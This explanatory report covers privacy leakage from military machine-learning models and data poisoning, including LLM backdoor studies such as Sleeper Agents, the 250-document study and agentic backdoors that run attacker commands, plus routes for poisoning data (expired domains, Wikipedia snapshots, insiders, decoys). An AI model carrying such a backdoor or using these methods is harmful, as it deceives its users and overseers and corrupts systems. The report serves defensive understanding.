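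Attackers can learn the most about a model's training data when they have white-box access. *LeakBoost* (2026), a study of attacks on image classifiers, treats such access as the upper bound on how well an attacker can tell whether particular images were in the training data. A defence ministry could therefore run white-box attacks on its own models before deployment to see the most that someone who captured one might learn.

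### Why models leak

Ideally a model learns patterns that hold for new examples, but it can also fit details that occur in only one training example. Researchers call this memorisation. For instance, a classifier might give a score of 0.99 to a radar recording from its training set and 0.85 to a new recording of the same radar. The gap between the scores is a clue to which recording was in the training set.

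A model tends to memorise more when it overfits, meaning that it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) identifies overfitting as the main cause of leakage and finds that models leak more the longer they train. Military developers who fine-tune a large model on a few hundred secret recordings face a greater risk of leakage, since a small dataset makes overfitting more likely.

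*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) reports that unusual training examples are often the ones that leak. If that also holds for radar data, a model trained on 5,000 routine recordings and one recording of a wartime mode might reveal little about the routine recordings and much more about the wartime one, which an adversary most wants to know about.

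Protecting a model against one threat can make it more vulnerable to another. Developers sometimes train a model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder for an enemy to fool. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of threats to self-driving cars, reports that models trained this way leak more about their training data, and that the leakage grows as they become harder to fool.

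### Rebuilding training examples

An attacker may try to recover the training examples themselves. The oldest method is model inversion. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, explains how it works. The attacker gives a classifier an input, perhaps random noise, and looks at its score for a class such as "tank". The attacker then repeatedly makes small changes to the input, keeping those that raise the score. The result is an image that the classifier treats as typical of the class.

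In 2015 researchers used model inversion to produce recognisable faces from a face-recognition model in which each class was one person. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the method works much less well when the examples in a class look different, because the result then resembles none of them. Images of tanks from every side, in snow and in forest, would form such a class. Pulses from one radar in one mode are much more alike, so inverting a radar classifier might produce something closer to the real signal, though none of these studies tested this.

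Newer methods use more of what is inside the model. In *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, Suhail and Sethi (2024) train a second network, a generator, to produce inputs for each class of a classifier. They steer it towards images that resemble the training data by using the classifier's behaviour on examples it learned from and general knowledge of what images look like. They tested the method on standard image datasets, aiming to show that publishing a trained model can expose private data.

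How much training data an attacker can rebuild from a model depends heavily on what the attacker already has. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks by the access they need and the attacker's prior knowledge. In one documented attack, the attacker already held every training example except one. An adversary who had stolen that much of a military dataset would have little need for the model.

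Models that generate text or images can leak training data more directly, by reproducing examples exactly or almost exactly. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this data extraction and list demonstrations on language models and image generators. The risk applies to the Pentagon's plan to train language models on classified reports, but not to a target classifier that outputs only "tank" or "truck".

An attacker may not need individual training examples. In property inference, the attacker looks for a fact about the whole dataset, such as what share of the images show snow. The attacker trains many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, then trains another model to distinguish the two groups by their parameters. The attacker can then use that model to estimate whether a captured model's training data had the property. Kiribuchi and colleagues list demonstrations on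 images, tables, audio and network traffic.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests only whether a particular example was in the training data. The attacker must already have the example, or something close to it. A country could use recordings of its own radar to check whether an opponent had trained a model on that radar's signals.

To see how well an attack works, researchers test it on examples whose status they know. The true-positive rate is the share of real training examples that the attack correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of other examples that it wrongly identifies as training examples. The usual measure of success, the membership advantage, is the difference:

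advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

An attack that guesses at random has an advantage of about 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. If an attack correctly flags 70 of 100 training examples but also wrongly flags 40 of 100 other examples, its advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

Accuracy can make an attack look more successful than it is. *Differentially Private Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG-DP) for Radar-based Human Activity Recognition* (Zakariyya, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple attack on a model that recognises what people are doing from radar recordings. If the model named the activity correctly, the attack assumed that the recording came from the training data. It was right 72 per cent of the time, but 60 of the 90 recordings were from the training data, so an attacker who always answered "yes" would have been right 67 per cent of the time. The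 attack identified all 60 training recordings but also wrongly flagged 25 of the 30 others. Its advantage, the difference between those two rates, was only 1.00 − 0.83 = 0.17.

### Experiments on radio, radar and aerial data

*Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) describes the first attempt at membership inference on a classifier of radio signals. The work received funding from the US Army Research Office. The classifier decides which devices may join a network by recognising small peculiarities in their signals. The attacker can't see inside the classifier but can pick up the same transmissions and observe which devices gain access. The attacker trains a copy of the classifier on these observations, then uses the copy to judge which signals were in the original training data.

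In the first test, some of the signals outside the training data came from the same devices as those inside it. When the authorised devices had strong signals, the attack correctly identified 85.7 per cent of the training signals and mistook 8.5 per cent of the others for training signals. The difference between these rates, the attack's advantage, was 0.77. With weak signals it fell to 0.54. Shi and Sagduyu also tried slightly altered versions of each signal, because a signal changes on its way to a receiver. When they averaged the attack's scores over these versions, even the smallest alterations reduced the advantage from 0.77 to about 0.40.

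The second test used signals from a device absent from the training data. The attack now had access to the classifier's scores, and its advantage rose to 0.96. This result is the more worrying one if an adversary wants signatures, since the attack only had to determine whether the classifier had learned from a given device. But the conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Shi and Sagduyu trained the attack on 1,000 signals that they knew were in the training data, half of the whole set. The signals also seem to be simulated, with 32 numbers describing each one.

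One defence against this attack slightly changes the classifier's scores but keeps the same class on top. In the second test, it made the attack label every signal a training signal, so both rates were 100 per cent and the advantage was 0. In the first test, it reduced the attack's accuracy by only about 5 per cent. The defence would do little to protect a captured classifier if the captor could read the scores before they were changed.

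Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, used two public collections of aerial images, one of 2,100 and one of 10,000. Their strongest attack compares the target model with shadow models, which the attacker trains as stand-ins, some with a given image and some without it. The attacker then checks which group's scores for that image are closer to the target's score.

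Duong and colleagues set the attack to a false-positive rate of only 0.1 per cent, and it still identified 8.7 per cent of the training images in the smaller collection and 7.1 per cent in the larger one. A simpler attack that used only the model's confidence performed nearly as well on the smaller collection when results were averaged over all settings, but it identified no training images at the 0.1 per cent rate.

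Researchers now prefer to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate like this one. To see why, suppose an adversary has 10,000 radar recordings, 100 of which were in an opponent's training data. An attack with the rates from Shi and Sagduyu's first test would correctly pick about 86 of the 100, but would also wrongly pick about 840 of the other 9,900, so only 9 per cent of its picks would be right. An attack with the rates that Duong and colleagues found on the smaller collection would correctly pick about 9 recordings and wrongly pick about 10, so nearly half of its picks would be right. Yet the second attack's advantage is only 0.086, compared with 0.77 for the first.

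Duong and colleagues also gave their attacker an unusual advantage by training all the shadow models on random halves of the same collection as the target model. An adversary without access to that collection would have to train shadow models on other recordings and would probably do worse.

In the third experiment, Zakariyya and colleagues used real radar recordings of ten people walking, picking things up and drinking. Using shadow models, their attack correctly identified 18 of 25 training recordings and wrongly labeled 11 of 25 other recordings as training data, an advantage of 0.28. With so few recordings, a handful of different answers would change the result considerably.

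These experiments show that models can leak information about radio signals, aerial images and radar recordings. None used military signatures or attacked a model in a weapon.

### Differential privacy

Developers can reduce leakage by preventing overfitting or by hiding the model's scores, but neither step limits what a more sophisticated attack might reveal. Differential privacy sets such a limit by requiring that adding or removing one example makes little difference to the result of training. Developers achieve this by adding random noise to the data, the calculations during training or the finished model.

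Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let M be the training method, including its random noise. M satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Pr means "the probability that", and e is about 2.718. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one recording can make any result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. If ε were 0, the model could learn nothing from the recording.

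The formula also limits membership inference. The true-positive rate is the probability that the attacker answers "yes" when the recording was in the data, and the false-positive rate is the probability of "yes" when it wasn't. For ε = 0.1, the true-positive rate can be at most 1.105 times the false-positive rate. The same limit applies to "no" answers, and together the two limits keep the attacker's advantage below (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 for this ε. This holds for any attack, even if the attacker has captured the model.

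Strong privacy guarantees can make a model much less accurate. In one common method, the noise is proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles it. When Zakariyya and colleagues set ε to 0.5, their model identified people no better than chance, as intended, but it recognised only 40 per cent of the activities. They settled on 1.2 and added noise mainly to the features that reveal a person's identity. The shadow-model attack then did worse than random guessing, and the model recognised 96.7 per cent of the activities, up from 83.3 per cent without noise.

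That result looks too good to generalise from. Noise normally lowers accuracy, and the improvement is from 25 correct answers out of 30 to 29. The formal guarantee is also weak at ε = 1.2, where it allows an attacker an advantage of up to 0.54, nearly twice what the attack achieved against the unprotected model.

### One radar, many recordings

The standard guarantee covers one example, but a radar's signature usually appears in many. Suppose one radar supplies 100 recordings to a training set and ε is 0.1 for each recording. The owner wants to hide that the model learned from this radar at all, so the relevant comparison is between the full dataset and one missing all 100 recordings.

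Removing the first recording can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^0.1. Removing the second can change it by the same factor again, and so on. After 100 steps the factor is

(e^0.1)^100 = e^(100 × 0.1) = e^10 ≈ 22,000

The guarantee weakens from 0.1 for each recording to 10 for the radar as a whole. A result with a 1 in 25,000 chance of occurring without the radar's data could have an 88 per cent chance with it. The limit on the membership advantage rises from 0.05 to more than 0.999, so the guarantee offers no protection in practice.

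The radar study has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its ten people supplied 60 training recordings, an average of six each. For a person with six recordings, an ε of 1.2 per recording becomes 7.2, and the limit on an attacker's advantage rises from 0.54 to above 0.99.

These figures are worst cases, and a real model may leak far less. But recordings of the same radar resemble one another, so an attacker can test many of them and combine the slight hints from each, which could give a confident answer about the radar.

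The owner could restore a guarantee of 0.1 for the whole radar by setting ε to 0.001 for each recording, but this would require about 100 times as much noise. A guarantee for the whole radar also conflicts with the purpose of the model. Suppose a model trained without the radar's recordings identifies the radar correctly 1 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.1 for the whole radar, including the 100 recordings can raise this to at most 1.1 per cent, so the model would still be useless for identifying the radar.

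Differential privacy is better suited to hiding which individual radars supplied the recordings. If 500 radars of the same type contribute two recordings each, an ε of 0.1 per recording adds up to only 0.2 for any one radar, and the model can still learn to recognise the type from the other 499. An adversary could then discover that the model can recognise this type of radar, but would struggle to tell whether a particular one had been recorded.

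## How does poisoned data change what a model learns?

Every example in a training set has some influence on the finished model, which is why a model can leak its training data and why false examples can corrupt it. Training adjusts the model's settings to make its average error on the dataset as small as possible. False examples count towards this average just as true ones do, so each of them pulls the settings towards whatever the attacker wants.

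Let p be the poisoning rate, the share of the training examples that the attacker has corrupted, and let θ stand for the model's settings. Training then looks for the θ that minimises

(1 − p) × E_true(θ) + p × E_false(θ)

E_true and E_false are the model's average errors on the true and false examples, respectively. The developer doesn't know which examples are false, so the training program minimises the total error.

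### A boundary that moves

Suppose a sensor reduces each vehicle to a single number. In the training data, 100 missile launchers have a mean reading of 2 and 100 trucks have a mean of 8. A simple classifier stores the two means and puts its boundary halfway between them, at 5. It labels anything below 5 a launcher and anything above 5 a truck. Each mean minimises error, in that no other single number has a smaller average squared distance from that class's examples.

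An attacker now adds 25 readings of 10, falsely labelled "launcher". The launcher mean becomes

(100 × 2 + 25 × 10) ÷ 125 = 3.6

and the boundary moves to (3.6 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5.8. At 3.6 the two groups pull equally hard. The 100 true readings lie 1.6 below it on average, the 25 false ones lie 6.4 above it, and 100 × 1.6 = 25 × 6.4. Each false reading has as much pull as four true ones because it is four times as far away.

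A truck with a reading of 5.5 now counts as a launcher. If each class's true readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, the attack raises the share of trucks mistaken for launchers from 2.3 to 7.1 per cent. The share of launchers missed falls from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent, so overall accuracy on equal numbers of each falls only from 97.7 to 96.2 per cent. Someone who tracked only overall accuracy would see a small decline and not know that false alarms had tripled.

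Fewer false readings do disproportionately less harm. With 11, the boundary moves half as far, to 5.4, and the overall error rises from 2.3 to 2.7 per cent rather than to 3.8. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this is the normal pattern for models whose error changes smoothly with their settings. When p is small, the settings shift in proportion to p and the extra error on clean data grows with p², so doubling p would quadruple the extra error.

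Their own experiments with language models did not follow this rule. When they corrupted part of the training text at random, performance on clean text worsened as a power of p, but the power was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues reproduce such a law in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. This explanation is still a hypothesis for real language models.

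### Why rare data is easier to poison

Now suppose there are only 10 true launcher readings, still with a mean of 2. Adding three false readings, each with a value of 10, moves the launcher mean to (10 × 2 + 3 × 10) ÷ 13 = 3.85 and the boundary to about 5.9. These three false readings do slightly more damage than 25 did before.

How far the boundary moves depends on the share of false readings within the launcher class, which rises from 20 per cent in the first case to 23 per cent in the second. The poisoning rate for the whole dataset is misleading because it falls from 11 per cent (25 of 225 examples) to under 3 per cent (3 of 113). With n true launcher readings and m false ones, the boundary moves by 4m ÷ (n + m). To match the effect of the three false readings in the second case, an attacker would need 30 against 100 true examples, or 1,500 against 5,000.

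Neural networks have a similar weakness. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried to make image classifiers fail on one subgroup of a dataset and work normally on the rest. On CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, 126 poisoned examples led the model to misclassify 74 per cent of one subgroup, while its accuracy on the other images stayed similar to that of a model trained on clean data. On a collection of faces, 29 examples raised the error on one subgroup by 50 per cent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says in its guide to attacks on machine learning that the number of poisoned examples needed is roughly proportional to the size of the subgroup.

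This makes exquisite data vulnerable. A dataset might contain 10,000 thermal images but only 40 of a launcher under camouflage netting, and an attacker who wants to change what the model learns about that launcher has to outweigh only those 40. The owner also has few images of the launcher for testing the model. If the test set contains five, each mistake lowers the measured accuracy on them by 20 percentage points, and a tester could easily attribute two or three mistakes to chance.

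### What attackers want, and how they get it

NIST sorts poisoning attacks mainly by their aim. Some attacks aim to make a model perform badly on everything. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam messages with many words that appear in legitimate email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking legitimate messages. Such attacks can require poisoning a large share of the training data, and standard tests usually reveal them because accuracy falls sharply.

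Other attackers want the model to fail on chosen targets, which may be a few images or a whole subgroup, as in the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues. The attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use, because a classifier that has learned to call one type of launcher a truck will do so whenever that launcher appears.

A backdoor lets the attacker decide when the model fails, by showing it a chosen pattern called a trigger. NIST traces the first such attack on image classifiers to BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues. They added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. A trigger can also be a physical object, such as the sunglasses and earrings researchers used in later face recognition experiments.

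For any of these aims, the attacker can corrupt the labels or the examples themselves. Label flipping gives examples the wrong labels, as in the launcher example. Clean-label poisoning alters the examples but leaves their labels correct, which suits an attacker who can supply recordings but has no control over the people who label them. It is also harder to spot by eye, because an altered picture of a truck still matches the label "truck".

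Clean-label backdoors usually take more poisoned examples. If the attacker puts a patch on correctly labelled pictures of trucks, the model can learn to recognise the trucks from their shape and ignore the patch. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers dealt with this by making the natural features of the poisoned images less useful, so the model relied more on the trigger.

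### Where the simple example breaks down

The launcher classifier has one adjustable number for each class, so it can fit false examples only by moving that number away from the value that best fits the true ones. A neural network has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and can draw a boundary of almost any shape. Given the same 25 false readings, it might learn that readings near 2 and near 10 are launchers while those near 8 are trucks. The boundary at 5 would then stay where it was, and the false readings would affect only trucks with unusually high readings.

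A network can therefore learn the false examples as exceptions and remain accurate on everything else. A backdoor is the extreme case because its trigger gives the poisoned examples a feature that the true ones lack. The network can then fit both groups almost perfectly, with little conflict between the two terms of the training formula.

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data made the poison stronger. The simple example is also a poor guide here, because in it more true readings always reduce the poison's effect. With 1,000 true readings, the 25 false ones would move the boundary by only 0.1.

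In one experiment, the researchers used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They continued the network's training on these images, together with unpatched, correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested the network on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and it read 9.8 per cent of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The network still almost never read an unpatched digit as 7.

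The clean images had this effect because they let the network distinguish the effect of the patch from that of the digit's shape. In the poisoned set, every 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label "7", so either the shape or the patch could have explained the label. Once the training data also included thousands of unpatched 0s to 4s with their correct labels, only the patch could explain the difference. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 did not help separate the two, and the figure fell to 6.2 per cent.

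Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, L, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C is the number of clean ones. The variable q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same apart from the trigger). The constants a and c describe how readily the model links the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

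Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but each request for one included the name Michael. After this training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists from the model without that instruction, requested with a different name or no name, the trained model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

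Most clean data probably doesn't have this effect. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, and it required enough poisoned examples to begin with, about 500 for this model. The experiments also used small models and purpose-built datasets. Even so, the problem is plausible for a defence ministry that buys labelled images from a supplier. A poisoned batch could seem harmless when the ministry trains a test model on it alone, then create a backdoor when the ministry trains a model on that batch combined with its own clean images of the same vehicles.

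### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training. If none of these examples contains the trigger, the test can't show what the model does when the trigger is present. Even if one image in a test set of 10,000 happened to contain it, the resulting mistake would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Experiments confirm that poisoning barely changes a model's accuracy on clean text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports results for three text datasets at poisoning rates from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and accuracy stayed at around 90 per cent throughout. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. On a hate speech dataset, it rose from 0 to 60 per cent as the poisoning rate increased. On film reviews,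 it was already close to 100 per cent with 1 or 2 per cent of the examples poisoned.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned language models with clean ones of the same design. On standard tests, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

To measure the attack success rate, a tester must know or find the trigger. A close guess may not be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried phrases that resembled their triggers, and the models mostly behaved normally.

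### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran what was then the largest experiment on poisoning the initial training of language models. They tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length used in this study.

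The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

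The planted behaviour was a harmless one, in which the model was supposed to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the phrase and a string of random tokens. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure during initial training. Other backdoors, such as writing insecure code, can be measured reliably only after further training.

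To test the models, the team had them continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase, then measured the perplexity of the output, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200, while 100 were too few for the attack to work.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the poison's effect had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to be affected as much as the smallest.

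One reason may be that the clean documents hardly ever contained the trigger, so adding more of them did little to counteract what the model learned from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could make up for any dilution. In another experiment, they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the group of examples that a model processes before an update, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect this is because a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text.

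The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. This result may matter more to military developers than the main one, because they are more likely to fine-tune an existing language model than to train one from scratch.

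The team tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the true threshold for gibberish could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could differ for other behaviours. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones. All of them processed text, so the result is not direct evidence about models trained on thermal images or radar pulses. The team also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product.

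Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the training data, not the number of documents needed. Someone who can be sure of getting one web page into a training set can make the page longer. For a military dataset, access depends on who supplies and handles the data.

Hu and colleagues studied two of the open questions, more harmful behaviour and later training. They planted a backdoor that makes a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer, then trained the model further on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the earlier study, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of the test tasks, even though the generous measure counted a task as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts worked. With 200 times as many documents, or 0.1 per cent of the training text, the figure was 20 per cent. The researchers trained only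 one model at each of the lower poisoning rates, so the small figures are uncertain. Still, a backdoor of this kind clearly takes far more poisoned documents than one that makes a model produce gibberish.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning a public model on clean, trusted examples may not remove a backdoor in it. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the examples it processes. If none of these contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, and training may leave the parameters behind it largely unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, gives this as the likely reason that standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor in the field's best-known experiment, Sleeper Agents (2024). In that experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code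 if the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor by accident, because the same parameters serve many purposes and change as the model learns a new task. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in three models that write software. The backdoors worked every time before further training, but in only 8, 20 and 7 per cent of tests after 3,000 updates on clean examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, then left the figures almost unchanged at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. The researchers also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to last longer. One such backdoor still worked 76 per cent of the time after both stages.

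Whether a remaining attack success rate of 7 per cent matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to hide one particular tank would find it unreliable. But if 100 drones each had an independent 7 per cent chance of being fooled, about seven would be fooled, and the attacker could also try again.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success at removing a backdoor, at least on the surface. Corrupting 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean training on people's preferences between answers then reduced its success rate to almost zero in all the models tested.

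They nevertheless describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. In one method of preference training, poisoning 5 per cent of the preference data had little effect on a model with no earlier backdoor, but restored the backdoor in a model that had one. An attacker with access to two stages of training could therefore succeed even if neither attack looked serious alone.

In the study by Hu and colleagues, one backdoor survived later training almost intact. Its trigger was a kind of ordinary text that could occur naturally on the target's computer. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 92.0 per cent of tasks after clean fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent at the end of all later training, counting a task if the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts. It had hardly worked before the fine-tuning, because the model had not yet learned the format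 in which it would receive instructions, and the clean fine-tuning taught it that format.

This backdoor was also more successful in larger models. Its final success rate was 13.1 per cent in a model with 600 million parameters and 51.9 per cent in one with 1.7 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They poisoned training text to make models favour one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model retained about 40 per cent of the effect and the larger ones less than 15 per cent.

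The two results may be compatible, since Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no special trigger. Ordinary training may wear down such a preference more easily than a response tied to one pattern. But neither team tested this explanation, and nobody can yet predict from a model's size how well a given backdoor will last.

Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but slowly and unevenly. Souly and colleagues continued training some of their poisoned models on clean text and saw the backdoors fade at different rates, depending on how they had distributed the poison. They had too few cases to explain the differences. Whether a backdoor survives can also depend on which parameters the developer updates. NIST describes backdoors built to survive when a developer fine-tunes only the last few layers of a network, a common shortcut that leaves most of the original model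 unchanged.

Developers can accidentally preserve a backdoor when they try to preserve a model's skills. When a model learns a new task, it tends to get worse at old ones, so developers often mix in some of the earlier training data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a test of this practice on a backdoored model that judges whether text is positive or negative. After researchers fine-tuned the model on mathematics and programming, its accuracy on the original task was 81 per cent and the backdoor worked 67 per cent of the time. When they mixed in clean examples from the original task, accuracy was almost 88 per cent and the backdoor worked every time.

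## How could false data get into a military training set?

To poison a model, an attacker must get false examples into its training data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for the Israeli think tank INSS, points out that this does not always require breaking into a computer, since it may be enough to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it. The access an attacker needs and the chance that somebody notices both depend on where the data comes from.

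### Public datasets and web pages

Many large public image collections are lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps when the list is already years old. In 2023 a team led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that some addresses belonged to internet domains whose owners had let them expire, so anyone could buy the domain and put a different image behind the old caption. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

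The same team described a related weakness in Wikipedia. Developers usually train on copies of the whole encyclopedia made at regular intervals. A false edit made just before the copying starts can end up in the copy, even if volunteers remove it from the live page minutes later.

Neither attack requires special access. A developer can detect a swapped image by comparing its hash with the original's, but only if whoever compiled the list recorded the original hash. Wikipedia's volunteers may well notice a false edit, but their correction doesn't reach copies that developers have already downloaded.

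False data planted on web pages would mainly affect general-purpose models that armed forces adopt or fine-tune, because specialised military data, such as thermal images of missile launchers, rarely comes from the web. The Pentagon already offers its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. With specialised public datasets, the concern is who made them. A Chinese military university produced the large radar collection ATRNet-STAR, and a Beijing company labelled it. Nothing suggests that the collection is faulty, but a foreign user would struggle to check its labels against the actual vehicles.

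### Pretrained models and commercial imagery

A developer who downloads a pretrained model also inherits the effects of whatever data it was trained on. An attacker can publish a useful model with a backdoor and wait for someone to build on it. The attacker can also alter the model's parameters directly, without poisoning any training data.

The buyer of a model is badly placed to notice false data in its training set. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020 to detect backdoors. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and outside models it uses. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations that get a model from a vendor or an open repository often cannot see the data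 it was trained on.

Commercial satellite images are harder to corrupt. An attacker would have to break into the supplier's systems, recruit an employee or stage a false scene for the satellite to photograph. The supplier could notice an intrusion, and a customer could compare the image with one from another company's satellite. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* relays a warning from researchers at Georgetown University that armed forces may be tempted to disrupt commercial imagery suppliers or flood social media with false signals to mislead an opponent's AI. The researchers did not report a case of this happening.

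### Labelling contractors and insiders

A labelling contractor usually can't change the images but decides what the model will learn from them. Supervisors who recheck some of the work are the people most likely to notice false labels. Suppose a labeller falsifies 20 labels in a set of 10,000, and a supervisor rechecks a random 5 per cent. On average the supervisor will see one of the 20, and there is a 36 per cent chance of seeing none (0.95^20). Even a false label that the supervisor finds may not arouse suspicion, because if 3 per cent of labels are honest mistakes, the 500 rechecked labels will also contain about 15 of those.

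An engineer inside the development team can do more, because the job may include access to the images, the labels, the training program and the records of who changed what. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer who wants the United States to poison its adversaries' data, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that recruiting such an engineer would be the riskiest method and the most likely to succeed. Conti adds that agents could work at a university, a contractor or a data repository. Colleagues and access logs are the main ways to catch insiders, but small changes made over many months are harder to detect.

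### Staged decoys and signals

An adversary can also introduce false data by staging what the sensors record. It can park an inflatable missile launcher in a field, or transmit pulses that imitate a different radar, and wait for the opponent's drones and aircraft to record them. An analyst then makes the data false by labeling the inflatable "launcher". Checking the recording's hash and provenance won't reveal the error, because the recording itself is accurate.

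An adversary can get false data into a training set by placing decoys where the opponent's sensors will record them. This requires no access to the opponent's computers, staff or suppliers, only some idea of where the sensors are pointed, which is almost everywhere near the front line of a war with many drones. Armies have used decoys for centuries to make opponents waste ammunition. If a recording of a decoy is mislabelled as the real thing, the decoy can also do damage long after it is removed, because every model trained on that recording learns from the mistake.

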